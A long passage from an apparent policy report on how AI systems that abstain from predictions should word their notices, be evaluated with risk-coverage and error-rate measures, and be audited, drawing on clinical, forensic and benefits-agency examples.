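In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure (severe shortness of breath). Three common causes are pneumonia, for which the standard treatment is antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three conditions or none, so each case needs three separate decisions.

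The researchers built 45 cases from real patients' records and took the combined judgement of at least four physicians as the right diagnosis. Each clinician then worked through nine cases in an online survey:

1. The first three cases came without AI.
2. The survey then introduced a model that scored each condition from 0 to 100, with 50 or more meaning that the patient probably had it.
3. For the last six cases, 125 clinicians saw every score. The other 134 saw most of the scores, but for some conditions they saw the message "the model defers to you".

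Before the last six cases, the 134 clinicians had to pick the correct meaning of that message from three options. The correct answer was that the model might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that clinicians should make their own assessment.

These are the results for the conditions on which the system withheld its prediction from the second group:

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Those predictions withheld |
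|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Condition missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Condition diagnosed when absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong predictions clearly did harm, and hiding them undid only part of it. Treatment accuracy was 55% after an abstention notice and 62% without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overtreatment returned to its usual level, but undertreatment did not. Out of 100 patients who needed a particular treatment, clinicians would fail to give it to 31 when working without AI and to 42 after an abstention notice. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment for these patients.

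The results for diagnosis are more reassuring. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome the researchers had named in advance, recovered almost completely. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Still, both kinds of diagnostic error moved in the direction one would expect if some clinicians took the notice as a mild "no", an explanation that Jabbour and colleagues suggest themselves. They also suggest that seeing a score for pneumonia may keep clinicians thinking about pneumonia and make them less likely to consider a condition whose score is withheld.

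The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference between the first column and the other two. Neither can explain the difference between the two AI groups, because both groups followed the same order.

The bigger limitation is how the researchers chose which predictions to withhold. They used the known diagnoses to find the wrong predictions, then added enough correct ones to make up about 11% of those withheld. A hospital couldn't do this because it wouldn't know the diagnoses in advance. The experiment therefore measures how clinicians react to the notice when the system is almost perfect at choosing when to give it.

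With that advantage, abstaining improved overall accuracy. The system withheld 28 of its 135 predictions. On the other 107, which were mostly right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every score and 83% for those who also saw abstentions. Weighting the two sets by size gives overall accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with abstention. A system that was less reliable at withholding incorrect predictions would gain less from abstaining, and could do worse than if it showed every prediction.

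Among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before, treatment accuracy was 61% both without AI and after an abstention, and undertreatment rose only from 35% to 37%. Among the other 181, accuracy fell from 64% to 55% and undertreatment rose from 30% to 43%. The researchers did not test these exploratory comparisons for significance. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians and more men, so experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

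### Wildlife photos and four kinds of message

An earlier experiment found that an abstention notice made people more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photos from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The system deferred when the model's score fell in a range where people tended to do better than the model. This rule is more realistic than one that uses the right answers to decide when to defer, but it was much less precise. The model was right on about 98% of the photos it kept and 58% of those it deferred, so most of the predictions the rule would withhold were correct.

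Each participant judged 80 deferred photos, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half. The researchers varied whether people saw the model's prediction and whether they saw a message that the model had deferred:

| | No deferral message | Deferral message |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% correct | 61.9% correct |
| Prediction shown | about 56.5% correct | about 59% correct |

(The bottom row comes from the published averages.) People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues think the message may have made people expect a difficult photo and concentrate harder. They did not measure how long people spent on each photo, which would have helped test this.

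The predictions did harm even though half of them were right, because the wrong ones lowered accuracy more than the correct ones raised it. Without a deferral message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Correct predictions had little room to help, since people already got most of those photos right. On the photos that the model got wrong, people were close to guessing, and a confident-looking answer easily swayed them. A caseworker may react similarly to a doubtful score on a claim that she also finds hard.

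Both experiments support hiding the doubtful prediction, but they differ on the notice's effect. The clinicians also seem to have noticed the difficulty, since they rated cases with a withheld prediction slightly harder (1.27 on a four-point scale, against 1.17 without AI), but this did not improve their performance. One possible reason is that they had three questions to answer and saw scores for some of them, whereas the people looking at photos had only one question, and the message was about it.

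The comparisons also differ. Bondi's participants knew throughout that they were working with an AI, so the 58.4% does not show how they would have done without one. Accuracy also combines missed animals with false alarms, so it could stay the same even if one rose and the other fell. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their exact pattern to hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with other levels of expertise. An agency can't assume that either result applies to its own staff, and when it tests them, it should count missed cases separately from wrong accusations.

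### When weak evidence counts as evidence against

The wording of an evidence grade can also backfire. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, gave people a summary of a theft trial in which an expert testified against the defendant. The expert stated the strength of the evidence either as a likelihood ratio or in words. The weakest ratio was 4.5, which should have made people slightly more suspicious of the defendant.

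According to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the National Association of Science Writers, people who read the number became slightly more suspicious. Those who instead read the matching words, "weak or limited", thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than before they heard the evidence. Over half of the participants reacted this way.

Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*. Martire and colleagues found it in both of their experiments (494 and 411 participants). It was clearest when the strength of the evidence was described in words, and it occurred only with evidence of guilt. Showing the strength of evidence visually may carry the same risk. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews a later experiment in which a cross just to the right of the middle of an unnumbered line produced the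 same effect. Many AI tools show their scores on coloured bars much like that line.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, attribute the effect to what listeners assume about the speaker. If a prosecutor calls only one witness, whose story is vague, jurors may reason that the prosecutor would have presented fingerprint evidence if there were any.

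Barnett and his co-authors tested this with a game. A contestant wants to convince a judge that five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more than 5 inches, but he may reveal only one. Suppose every length is equally common and he reveals a 6-inch stick. If he picked it at random, it is weak evidence for his claim. But if he picked his longest, none of the other four is longer than 6 inches, and the average of all five is probably about 4 inches.

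Linglib's *Weak Evidence Effect*, a summary of the data, reports that 67% of participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When shown weak evidence, these participants gave an average answer of 34.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral, so the evidence had moved them away from the contestant's claim.

On this account, the reaction is often sensible. It becomes a mistake when the person or program presenting the evidence did not pick it as the best item from a full search. In the warehouse case, the car park permit was the only evidence because the payroll file was late. A caseworker who reads "weak evidence: car park permit" may conclude that the software checked the payroll and found nothing. To prevent this, the agency could list which records the software searched and which were missing. The jury and stick experiments did not test this remedy.

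Under the rule in the previous section, the system abstains on most claims that would otherwise get a flag with a low evidence grade, so caseworkers would seldom see such flags. But an agency whose flags lead only to a friendly phone call may decide to show them. It should then state separately which way the evidence points and how good it is. "Suggests undeclared wages. Evidence grade: low, because the payroll file is missing" is less likely to be misread as evidence against undeclared wages than "weak evidence of undeclared wages".

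### Labels, words and numbers

Leaving the grade off the screen would avoid the weak evidence effect, but people don't treat a missing grade as a reason for caution. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed 2,140 Americans versions of a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of Covid-19. People who saw no label responded as if the evidence was high quality, and adding a "high" label made no significant difference. A "low" label made people less willing to wear eye protection, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw the "low" label would be less willing than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 55% of the time.

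The result comes from members of the public reading health advice, but it suggests that caseworkers will also take a "30%" shown without a grade as a solid figure. "Low" would then be the most useful grade to display, though the word alone may be too mild to change much. An agency that wants a low grade to change what caseworkers do should attach a rule to it, such as one that nobody stops a payment on the basis of a low-graded flag.

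Researchers have long argued over whether to give people words or numbers. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how ordinary people understand the strength of forensic evidence and found no format that was clearly best. Many of the studies asked people how likely a suspect was to be guilty before and after they heard the expert, which lets researchers calculate how much weight the evidence really carried:

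effective likelihood ratio = odds after the evidence / odds before the evidence

Someone who moves from odds of 1 to 4 (20%) to even odds (50%) has used a ratio of 4, whatever ratio the expert gave. In nearly all the studies, people used a much smaller ratio than the expert gave. When the expert gave a ratio of 1 million, the typical person often used a ratio below 10. Neither words nor numbers fixed this.

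Explanations hardly helped either. In one of the reviewed experiments, an expert explained to some participants what a likelihood ratio means. Excluding people with ambiguous answers, 7 of the 232 who heard the explanation used the ratio correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 who did not hear it.

People can usually tell strong evidence from weak, but perhaps only roughly. In the theft trial, ratios of 450 and 495,000 had much the same effect. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may sort ratios into two groups, divided somewhere between 100 and 450. If so, a flag with a ratio of 16 and a payroll entry with a ratio of 50 would seem about equally strong.

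People's existing beliefs about a type of evidence also affect how much weight they give it. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, gave 541 people DNA or shoeprint evidence with a ratio of either 100 or 1 million. When participants answered in odds, they gave DNA evidence more weight at the larger ratio, however the expert expressed it. They did the same for shoeprints only when the expert stated the chance of a random match. People may not have believed that a shoeprint could be so conclusive. Caseworkers who have seen many false alarms from flight data may likewise discount it, whatever number the screen shows.

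These results are a good reason not to show caseworkers likelihood ratios. Unlike a forensic laboratory, an agency knows its own base rate and can have the software combine that rate with the likelihood ratio. The agency can then show caseworkers how similar flags turned out, for example "Staff checked 40 similar flags and 12 were right".

This format has some support. *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* reports that mock jurors made better-calibrated judgements when they learned how often forensic examiners are right and wrong than when they read likelihood ratios. Giving jurors both kinds of information did not improve their understanding, so adding a likelihood ratio would only take up space.

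A language model may also hedge in its own words, as in "There is some indication that the claimant may have moved in with a partner." The results for "weak or limited" suggest that some caseworkers would find such a sentence reassuring. Others might overlook the hedges and remember only the partner. None of the experiments in this section used hedged text from a language model, so they can't show which reaction is more common. The agency can avoid this problem by having the model state only what it found, such as "A letter dated 3 March names a partner at this address". The probability and the grade then go in separate fields and come from methods the agency has tested.

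### Learning what a confidence figure means

Reviewers can also learn from experience how far to trust a score. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people play 50 short rounds. In each one, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. They found out immediately whether they had judged correctly. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants fell into four groups according to how its confidence related to its accuracy:

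| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Someone who knew the pattern from the start could have scored 97%. People who faced a consistently overconfident or underconfident AI learned to correct for it about as well as the first group learned to use an AI whose confidence was accurate. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn to correct for. In that group, 44% of participants were still below 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

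Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If the AI states confidence *c*, a person believes that it is right with probability *v*:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

*b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly she reacts to its stated confidence. After each round, she adjusts both in proportion to how wrong her belief was. At the start, people took a stated 50% to mean about 65%, but after 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, they took it to mean about 13%.

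A single surprise can change a person's trust in an AI a good deal. If she thinks that the overconfident AI's "90%" answers are right 80% of the time, seeing one turn out wrong would lower her belief to about 70%, at the average learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated.

Learning is much harder in a benefits office, where a caseworker may wait months to find out whether a flag was right and rarely hears about an ineligible claim that she approved. Unlike a caseworker, the participants had no evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's. What reviewers learn also applies to only one version of the software. If the agency corrects scores that staff have learned to discount, staff will trust the corrected ones too little until they learn again, so the agency should announce the change and let them practise with the new scores.

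The results for reversed confidence also suggest that reviewers may misread scales on which a higher number means something worse. The Admiralty code, for example, rates a report from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). If an agency shows this rating next to a percentage, its caseworkers have to read a higher number as worse in the rating but better in the percentage.

### Wording for each output

The agency needs wording that keeps its three outputs apart. These examples use the figures from earlier sections:

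| Output | Example |
|---|---|
| Concern found | "Payroll shows warehouse wages in three months of this claim. Estimated chance that the claimant had undeclared wages: 96%. Evidence grade: moderate, because staff have checked few similar claims." |
| No concern found | "The software checked the payroll, address and household records and found no reason for concern. About 4 in every 1,000 claims with this result turn out to be ineligible." |
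| No signal | "Not assessed. The payroll file for April to June has not arrived." |

The second message includes the remaining risk because reviewers could otherwise take "no concern found" as proof that there is no problem. The third should look different from the second, with its own heading and no green tick. The experiments above did not compare such wordings or layouts, so these design choices are reasonable guesses.

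When a system abstains on only one of several questions about a case, the agency also has to decide whether to show the other scores. Hiding them would keep them from drawing attention away from the unanswered question, but it would also remove predictions that are mostly right and that considerably helped the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study. A better first attempt is to show the scores and list the unanswered question above them, at the top of the screen. Jabbour and colleagues did not vary the layout, so an agency would have to test this.

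### Giving a reason for abstaining

The message "The model defers to you" leaves the reviewer to guess why the system abstained. Knowing the reason can also help her decide what to do next, such as requesting a missing record or asking a senior colleague about a disputed definition. If the claim is unlike anything in the training data, she should read it from the beginning and not rely on how the last few claims turned out.

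Some reasons for abstaining reveal part of what the system withheld. About 25% of the 6,500 claims on which the software abstained in the previous section are ineligible, so a notice that the software has no information about such a claim would be untrue. The caseworker might then assume the usual 2% ineligibility rate and stop checking too early. But a "medium risk" notice would give the caseworker a signal that the agency has decided to withhold.

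A fair compromise is to tell all staff, in training, that about one in four claims in this queue is ineligible. This describes the queue rather than any particular claimant, and caseworkers would work it out within a few weeks anyway. Claims with a missing record should go into a separate queue, because the delay may be the only unusual thing about them. None of the experiments tested stated reasons, so the agency can't know in advance whether they would prevent the undertreatment that Jabbour and colleagues saw.

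### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

Jabbour's clinicians read the patient's details before they saw the model's scores, but they did not have to commit to an answer first. An agency could ask its caseworkers to record a provisional decision before the software shows anything. This is an example of a "cognitive forcing function", a screen feature that makes people think before they accept an answer. Bondi and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that such features can reduce overreliance on AI.

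Having caseworkers decide before they see the signal also gives the agency a steady supply of decisions that no score has influenced. Once staff have properly investigated a sample of those claims, the agency can estimate the error rates *f* and *m* and see how often a signal changes a correct decision into a wrong one.

Asking reviewers for a provisional decision before showing them the signal makes every claim take longer, and they may defend their first answer because they have written it down. It makes sense to ask for one on types of claim where a mistake would do serious harm, and to show the signal straight away on the rest. The agency should choose these claims by type and not by score, or reviewers could infer something about the score from the request. Neither the clinician experiment nor the photo experiment compared the two orders, so the case for this approach rests on research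 about AI advice in general, not about abstentions.

### Practice with feedback

Explaining abstention once is probably not enough, since the clinicians in Jabbour's study had all confirmed what the notice meant before they began. Li and Steyvers's results suggest practice instead. A new caseworker could work through 50 settled claims using the software's real output, and learn the true result after each one. The set should include abstentions on claims that turned out to be ineligible, so that she sees that "not assessed" does not mean "nothing wrong". It should also include abstentions on eligible claims, or she will learn to treat every abstention as evidence against the claim.

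An agency can't fill the whole practice set with ineligible claims either, because staff would come to expect far more of them than they will see at work. It could use a realistic mix for most of the practice and put the extra ineligible claims in a separate, labeled exercise. Li and Steyvers tested people on a single simple task with no abstentions, so 50 claims may not be enough.

### One notice in two versions

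Take the warehouse claimant again, before her payroll file arrives. A poor notice would be:

> Undeclared wages: weak evidence. The model defers to you.

A caseworker could read this as an accusation, as reassurance or as an apology. A better notice would be:

> The software has not assessed this claim for undeclared wages because the payroll file for April to June, which could settle the question, has not arrived. The lack of a score does not mean that the claim is in order. The next step is to ask the employer for pay records and then choose one answer: wages found, no wages found, or still unknown.

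The permit stays in the claimant's file, where the caseworker can judge it for herself. The evidence for each part of the better notice varies a good deal:

| Choice | Direct evidence |
|---|---|
| Say openly that the system abstained | Mixed. It made people more accurate with photos, but clinicians gave fewer needed treatments. |
| Hide the doubtful score | Both experiments support it, though the withheld predictions were wrong at least half the time. |
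| Avoid "weak evidence" | Good evidence from mock jurors, but none from caseworkers. |
| Say which record is missing | Not tested in these experiments. |
| Say that the claim may not be in order | Doubtful. Clinicians confirmed a similar statement beforehand and still undertreated. Nobody tested it on the notice itself. |
| Name the next step | Not tested in these experiments. |
| Require an answer | Unclear. Clinicians had to rate every condition, including the withheld ones, but no group had a form without this requirement. |

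The last row may matter more than it seems. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to score every condition, and their diagnoses recovered almost completely. But they selected only the treatments they wanted to give, so a treatment they hadn't considered counted as a decision not to give it. This may partly explain why treatment recovered less than diagnosis, and it is why the better notice makes the caseworker choose "no wages found" instead of leaving a box empty.

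## Testing a system that can abstain

Once an agency has chosen its cut-offs and written its notices, it has to test whether the whole arrangement works. Testing is harder when a system can abstain, because the system can lower its error rate just by answering fewer cases. A test therefore has to cover the cases the system passed to people as well as the ones it answered.

### Selective risk against coverage

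Developers usually start with a risk–coverage curve. They rank a set of settled cases by the system's confidence, from highest to lowest, and calculate the error rate for the top case, the top two, the top three and so on. Then they plot these rates against coverage, the share of cases included. If confidence is a good guide to correctness, the curve starts near zero and rises to the error rate for all cases.

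Suppose two systems each process ten claims and get two wrong. System A's mistakes are its most confident and least confident answers, and system B's are its fourth and fifth most confident:

| Claims answered | A: wrong answers | A: selective risk | B: wrong answers | B: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 2 | 40% |
| 8 | 1 | 13% | 2 | 25% |
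| 10 | 2 | 20% | 2 | 20% |

B is better if the agency wants answers on up to three claims, and A is better for five to nine. The most common summary, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), averages the selective risk over every level of coverage. Lower is better, and B scores 0.19 to A's 0.30.

Most of A's score comes from one mistake. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that AURC gives confident mistakes far too much weight. A system can get a better AURC than another that is more accurate and ranks its answers better. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of cases, including those on which the system abstained, before averaging. A has the better AUGRC, 0.11 against 0.13. AUGRC is also easy to interpret, as it is roughly the chance that, for two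 cases drawn at random, the system got both wrong, or got one wrong and was more confident in that answer than in the right one.

When Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, switching the measure from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one example, the most confident mistakes were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled pictures, so AURC may amplify faults in the labels. An agency that tests its model on disputed household rulings would have the same problem.

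AURC has other weaknesses. It depends on the overall error rate, so *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) compares scores only within a single model. That paper also tried to reproduce an earlier result and found that the original had not stated the range of coverage behind its figures. Subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking gives "excess" AURC, which is meant to remove the effect of accuracy, but Traub and colleagues cite research showing that some of the effect remains. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling the results of several test rounds can give a noticeably different AURC from averaging the rounds.

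For a benefits agency, the worst problem with AURC is that it normally counts all errors equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even though one makes more harmful mistakes, and that weighting errors by harm can reverse AURC's ranking of systems. For example, if A's confident mistake was a wrongful flag, it did twice as much harm as a missed claim would have, under the weights in the earlier section.

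These summaries are most useful for choosing between models before anyone has set a cut-off. After that, an agency needs the results at the cut-off it will use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports coverage at a target risk, which is the share of cases a system can answer while keeping its error rate below a chosen level. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) checks whether the target holds on new data. If a system tuned for a 3% error rate has a 4.5% error rate on that data, the gap is 1.5 percentage points, and the paper averages such gaps over a range of targets.

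### The errors behind 85% accuracy

Even at a fixed cut-off, a good error rate can hide a dangerous pattern of errors. In the gut-image study by Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when the system answered only the most certain quarter of the 5,909 changed images. The published rates imply roughly these results for the 1,477 images it answered:

| | Abnormal | Normal |
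|---|---|---|
| System answered "abnormal" | 321 | 14 |
| System answered "normal" | 204 | 938 |

*Sensitivity*, the share of abnormal images that the system catches, rose from 46.1% on the full set (the paper elsewhere gives 41.7%) to only 61.1%. *Specificity*, the share of normal images that it correctly calls normal, rose from 84.5% to 98.5%. Almost all the remaining errors were therefore missed abnormalities. About 4% of the system's "abnormal" answers were wrong, compared with 18% of its "normal" answers, although it was supposedly confident of both. A hospital could reasonably let this system flag images as abnormal but not pass them as normal.

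Accuracy rose only because the harder images were excluded from the calculation. The system's answers on the remaining 1,477 images were the same as before. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues say that the two accuracy figures are not directly comparable. The deferred images included about 1,900 of the roughly 2,500 abnormal ones, so the system found only 13% of all the abnormalities in the test. The researchers suggest choosing the coverage that meets a minimum sensitivity and deferring the rest of the images.

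### Is an inconclusive finding an error?

Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to count abstentions. An examiner who compares two fingerprints or two cartridge cases can report an identification (they come from the same source), an exclusion (they do not) or an inconclusive result. American judges are supposed to consider a technique's error rate before they admit evidence based on it. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains that calculating this rate requires deciding how to count the inconclusive results.

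Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of items from different sources. They report 20 false matches, 380 inconclusives and 600 exclusions. Three rules give very different error rates:

| Rule | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep inconclusives in the total, but not as errors | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Leave inconclusives out | 20 / 620 | 3.2% |
| Count inconclusives as errors | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |

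The argument for 2% is that an examiner who reports an inconclusive result makes no claim about the source, so the result can't be a false claim. The figure also measures how often a comparison with somebody else's fingerprint will produce a false match, which matters to innocent people. But an examiner who reported every comparison as inconclusive would have an error rate of zero.

The case for 3.2% is that a test of examiners' judgements should include only the comparisons on which they made a judgement. A court that hears a definite conclusion wants to know how reliable definite conclusions are. (Neither figure is the chance that a reported match is wrong, which also depends on how many pairs really do match.) Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, made this argument about a study of handwriting examiners, who had made 114 false matches in 3,713 decisions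 about samples from different writers, or 3.1%. Excluding inconclusives left 3,166 decisions and raised the rate to 3.6%. Kukucka said the lower figure in effect counted inconclusives as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had counted inconclusives neither as errors nor as correct, and that the higher figure was one of many they had reported.

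The two ways of scoring systems A and B differ in the same way as the 2% and 3.2% figures. AURC divides errors by the number of cases answered, and AUGRC divides them by the total number of cases.

The case for 40% is that every pair should have been excluded, and 400 comparisons did not end in exclusion. An innocent suspect whose comparison is inconclusive remains a suspect. Critics also fear that examiners use the option to avoid a decision when the evidence is good enough to make one. *How to make better forensic decisions* objects to the option itself, partly because of its effect on the quality of validation data. But if every inconclusive counts as an error, examiners who are unsure have a reason to guess, just as tests that give no credit for "I don't know" reward language models for guessing. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (Biedermann,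 Bozza and colleagues, 2019) uses decision theory to defend the inconclusive result as a legitimate conclusion. Chow's rule supports this view, since abstaining sometimes has the lowest expected loss.

A compromise is to count an inconclusive as an error only if a panel of experts thinks the evidence was good enough to decide. If the panel thought so for 100 of the 380, the error rate would be 12%. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, reject this because agreement with a panel is not the same as accuracy. They work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and they want laboratories to publish every outcome for both kinds of pair instead of relying on error rates. Two of their invented methods show why:

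| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 3, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Method 3, different sources | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Method 4, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Method 4, different sources | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Methods 3 and 4 each make false matches and false exclusions 1% of the time. But Method 3 is four times as likely to return an inconclusive result when the items come from different sources as when they come from the same source. The reverse is true of Method 4, so a juror who treated the two methods' inconclusive results alike would be wrong about at least one of them.

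The full table is also the best choice for a benefits agency, with two rows (eligible and ineligible) and three columns (flagged, abstained and cleared). In the earlier example with 6,500 abstentions, it would show that the model abstained on 80% of ineligible claims and 5% of eligible ones, which no single error rate would show.

Swofford and colleagues also distinguish how well a method performs from whether someone followed it. An abstention can be inappropriate, as when the software reports "scan illegible" for a clear scan, even though it is neither right nor wrong about the claim. The agency can check a sample of abstentions by comparing each stated reason with the file.

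### Small tumours and other withheld cases

The cases a system withholds are rarely representative of all cases. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained three models to outline liver tumours on CT scans and tested them on patients from other hospitals. In the larger test set, of 118 patients, they ranked one model's results by its confidence and deferred the lowest 30%. The model failed completely on 28.8% of all the scans but on only 7.2% of those not deferred.

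The improvement came largely from removing small tumours. The 35 deferred patients had a median tumour volume of 1.9 millilitres, compared with 27 millilitres for the remaining patients. Volumes were below 5 millilitres in 66% of the deferred patients and 17% of the rest. Patients with such small tumours made up 31.4% of this test set but only 1.9% of the training set. A hospital that saw only the results for the answered scans might conclude that the model works well on liver tumours in general, when it works well mainly on large ones.

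The model had drawn no tumour on 22 of the 35 deferred scans. Kutlu and colleagues gave these empty results a confidence of zero, so the system deferred them first. Removing them accounted for all the improvement until the system had deferred about a fifth of the scans, and the model's confidence helped only after that. The rule worked well here because every patient in the test had a tumour. In a clinic, a healthy liver should also produce an empty result, and the system would defer all of those scans too. A test for clinical use would need to include patients without tumours.

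Some failures are never deferred because the model is confident in its wrong output. Another of the three models always drew something, even if it was in the wrong place. On scans where it failed completely, the highest probability it assigned averaged about 98%, so deferring low-confidence cases helped this model much less.

An agency can check whether a system abstains more often on some groups of claims by comparing the cases it withheld with the cases it answered, broken down by claim type, region, size and missing records. If the system abstained on nearly all the claims from one group, the agency should describe it as untested on that group, whatever its overall error rate.

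### When abstention widens a gap

Abstention can improve the average while making matters worse for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) points out that this is easy to miss because average accuracy generally rises. In an invented example, a system has to answer 10,000 claims and then gets the option to abstain:

| | Employees | Self-employed | All |
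|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors without abstention | 450 (5%) | 200 (20%) | 650 (6.5%) |
| Claims answered with abstention | 8,400 | 500 | 8,900 |
| Errors with abstention | 168 (2%) | 125 (25%) | 293 (3.3%) |

The overall error rate halves, but the rate for self-employed claimants whom the system still answers rises from 20% to 25%. This could happen if the model confidently mistakes irregular earnings for undeclared wages. Its doubtful answers about self-employed people would then be right more often than its confident ones, so withholding the doubtful answers would raise the error rate among those that remain. Half of self-employed claimants also have to wait for a caseworker, compared with 7% of employees.

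This effect does not always occur. According to the 2020 paper, abstention can still work well when the model is equally accurate for each group before it abstains. In the COMPAS experiments described earlier, abstention rates were nearly equal for white and non-white defendants. An agency should therefore report coverage and both kinds of error for each group, and fix the underlying model before adding abstention.

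### A warning instead of a blank

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue that withholding predictions can itself be unfair. They reason that models tend to be less certain about groups with little or poor data, so a rule that withholds uncertain predictions will send more people from those groups to staff who decide without AI. Those decisions may be slower and less consistent, so two equally creditworthy loan applicants could be treated differently because the lender has less data on people like one of them. In their view, this could be indirect discrimination under British equality law unless the lender can justify it.

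They propose "selective friction" instead, in which the reviewer always sees the prediction and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. Everyone then goes through the same process, and the reviewer loses no information. They also suggest recalibrating the model or setting different thresholds for different groups.

Sargeant and colleagues admit that friction could also do harm. A lender might ignore the flag, or treat it as a reason to refuse a loan that the model would have granted. They cite research in which most human overrides of a model were either no better than random or favoured groups already better off. They also doubt that the written warnings an American court ruling requires with COMPAS scores make judges more sceptical. They offer two hypothetical case studies and no experiment, and they leave open whether friction leads to better decisions.

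The wildlife-photo experiment in the previous section tested something close to it. People who saw a doubtful prediction with a deferral message did better than those who saw the prediction alone, but worse than those who saw only the message. Half the predictions in that test were wrong, so the case for friction is stronger when uncertain predictions are still usually right, or when unaided staff are badly inconsistent. An agency could find out which design works better for its own staff by randomly assigning uncertain claims to one or the other, then comparing mistakes and waiting times.

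### Errors that nobody looks for

All these measures require the right answer for every case, which most organisations don't have. In the first section's example, the model flagged 6,500 claims and missed 400 ineligible ones. If staff investigate only the flagged claims, the agency learns about the 1,600 ineligible claims the model caught but not the 400 it missed. Its records would look the same if the model had missed 4,000. If developers then treat every uninvestigated claim as eligible when they train the next model, they will teach it to clear claims like the ones the current model missed.

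Caseworkers' mistakes can also go unnoticed on claims where the system abstains. If it abstains on those 6,500 claims and caseworkers miss a quarter of the ineligible ones, another 400 errors will remain among claims that people have checked.

The remedy is a random audit:

1. A computer draws separate random samples of cleared and abstained claims. Staff must not choose them, because they would choose the ones that look suspicious.
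2. Investigators examine each claim as thoroughly as they would a flagged one, without knowing what the system or the first caseworker concluded.
3. The agency keeps paying the claimant unless the investigators find a real problem, since most people in the sample have done nothing wrong.
4. The agency scales the results up to the whole group.

A small audit can be falsely reassuring. Suppose investigators check 50 cleared claims and find no errors. If the true error rate were *r*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *r*)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is 5.8%, so the agency can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 6%. A rate of 5.8% would mean more than 5,000 missed claims among the 93,500 that the model cleared.

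| Audits with no errors | Highest plausible error rate | Missed claims among 93,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 5,400 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 930 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 93 |

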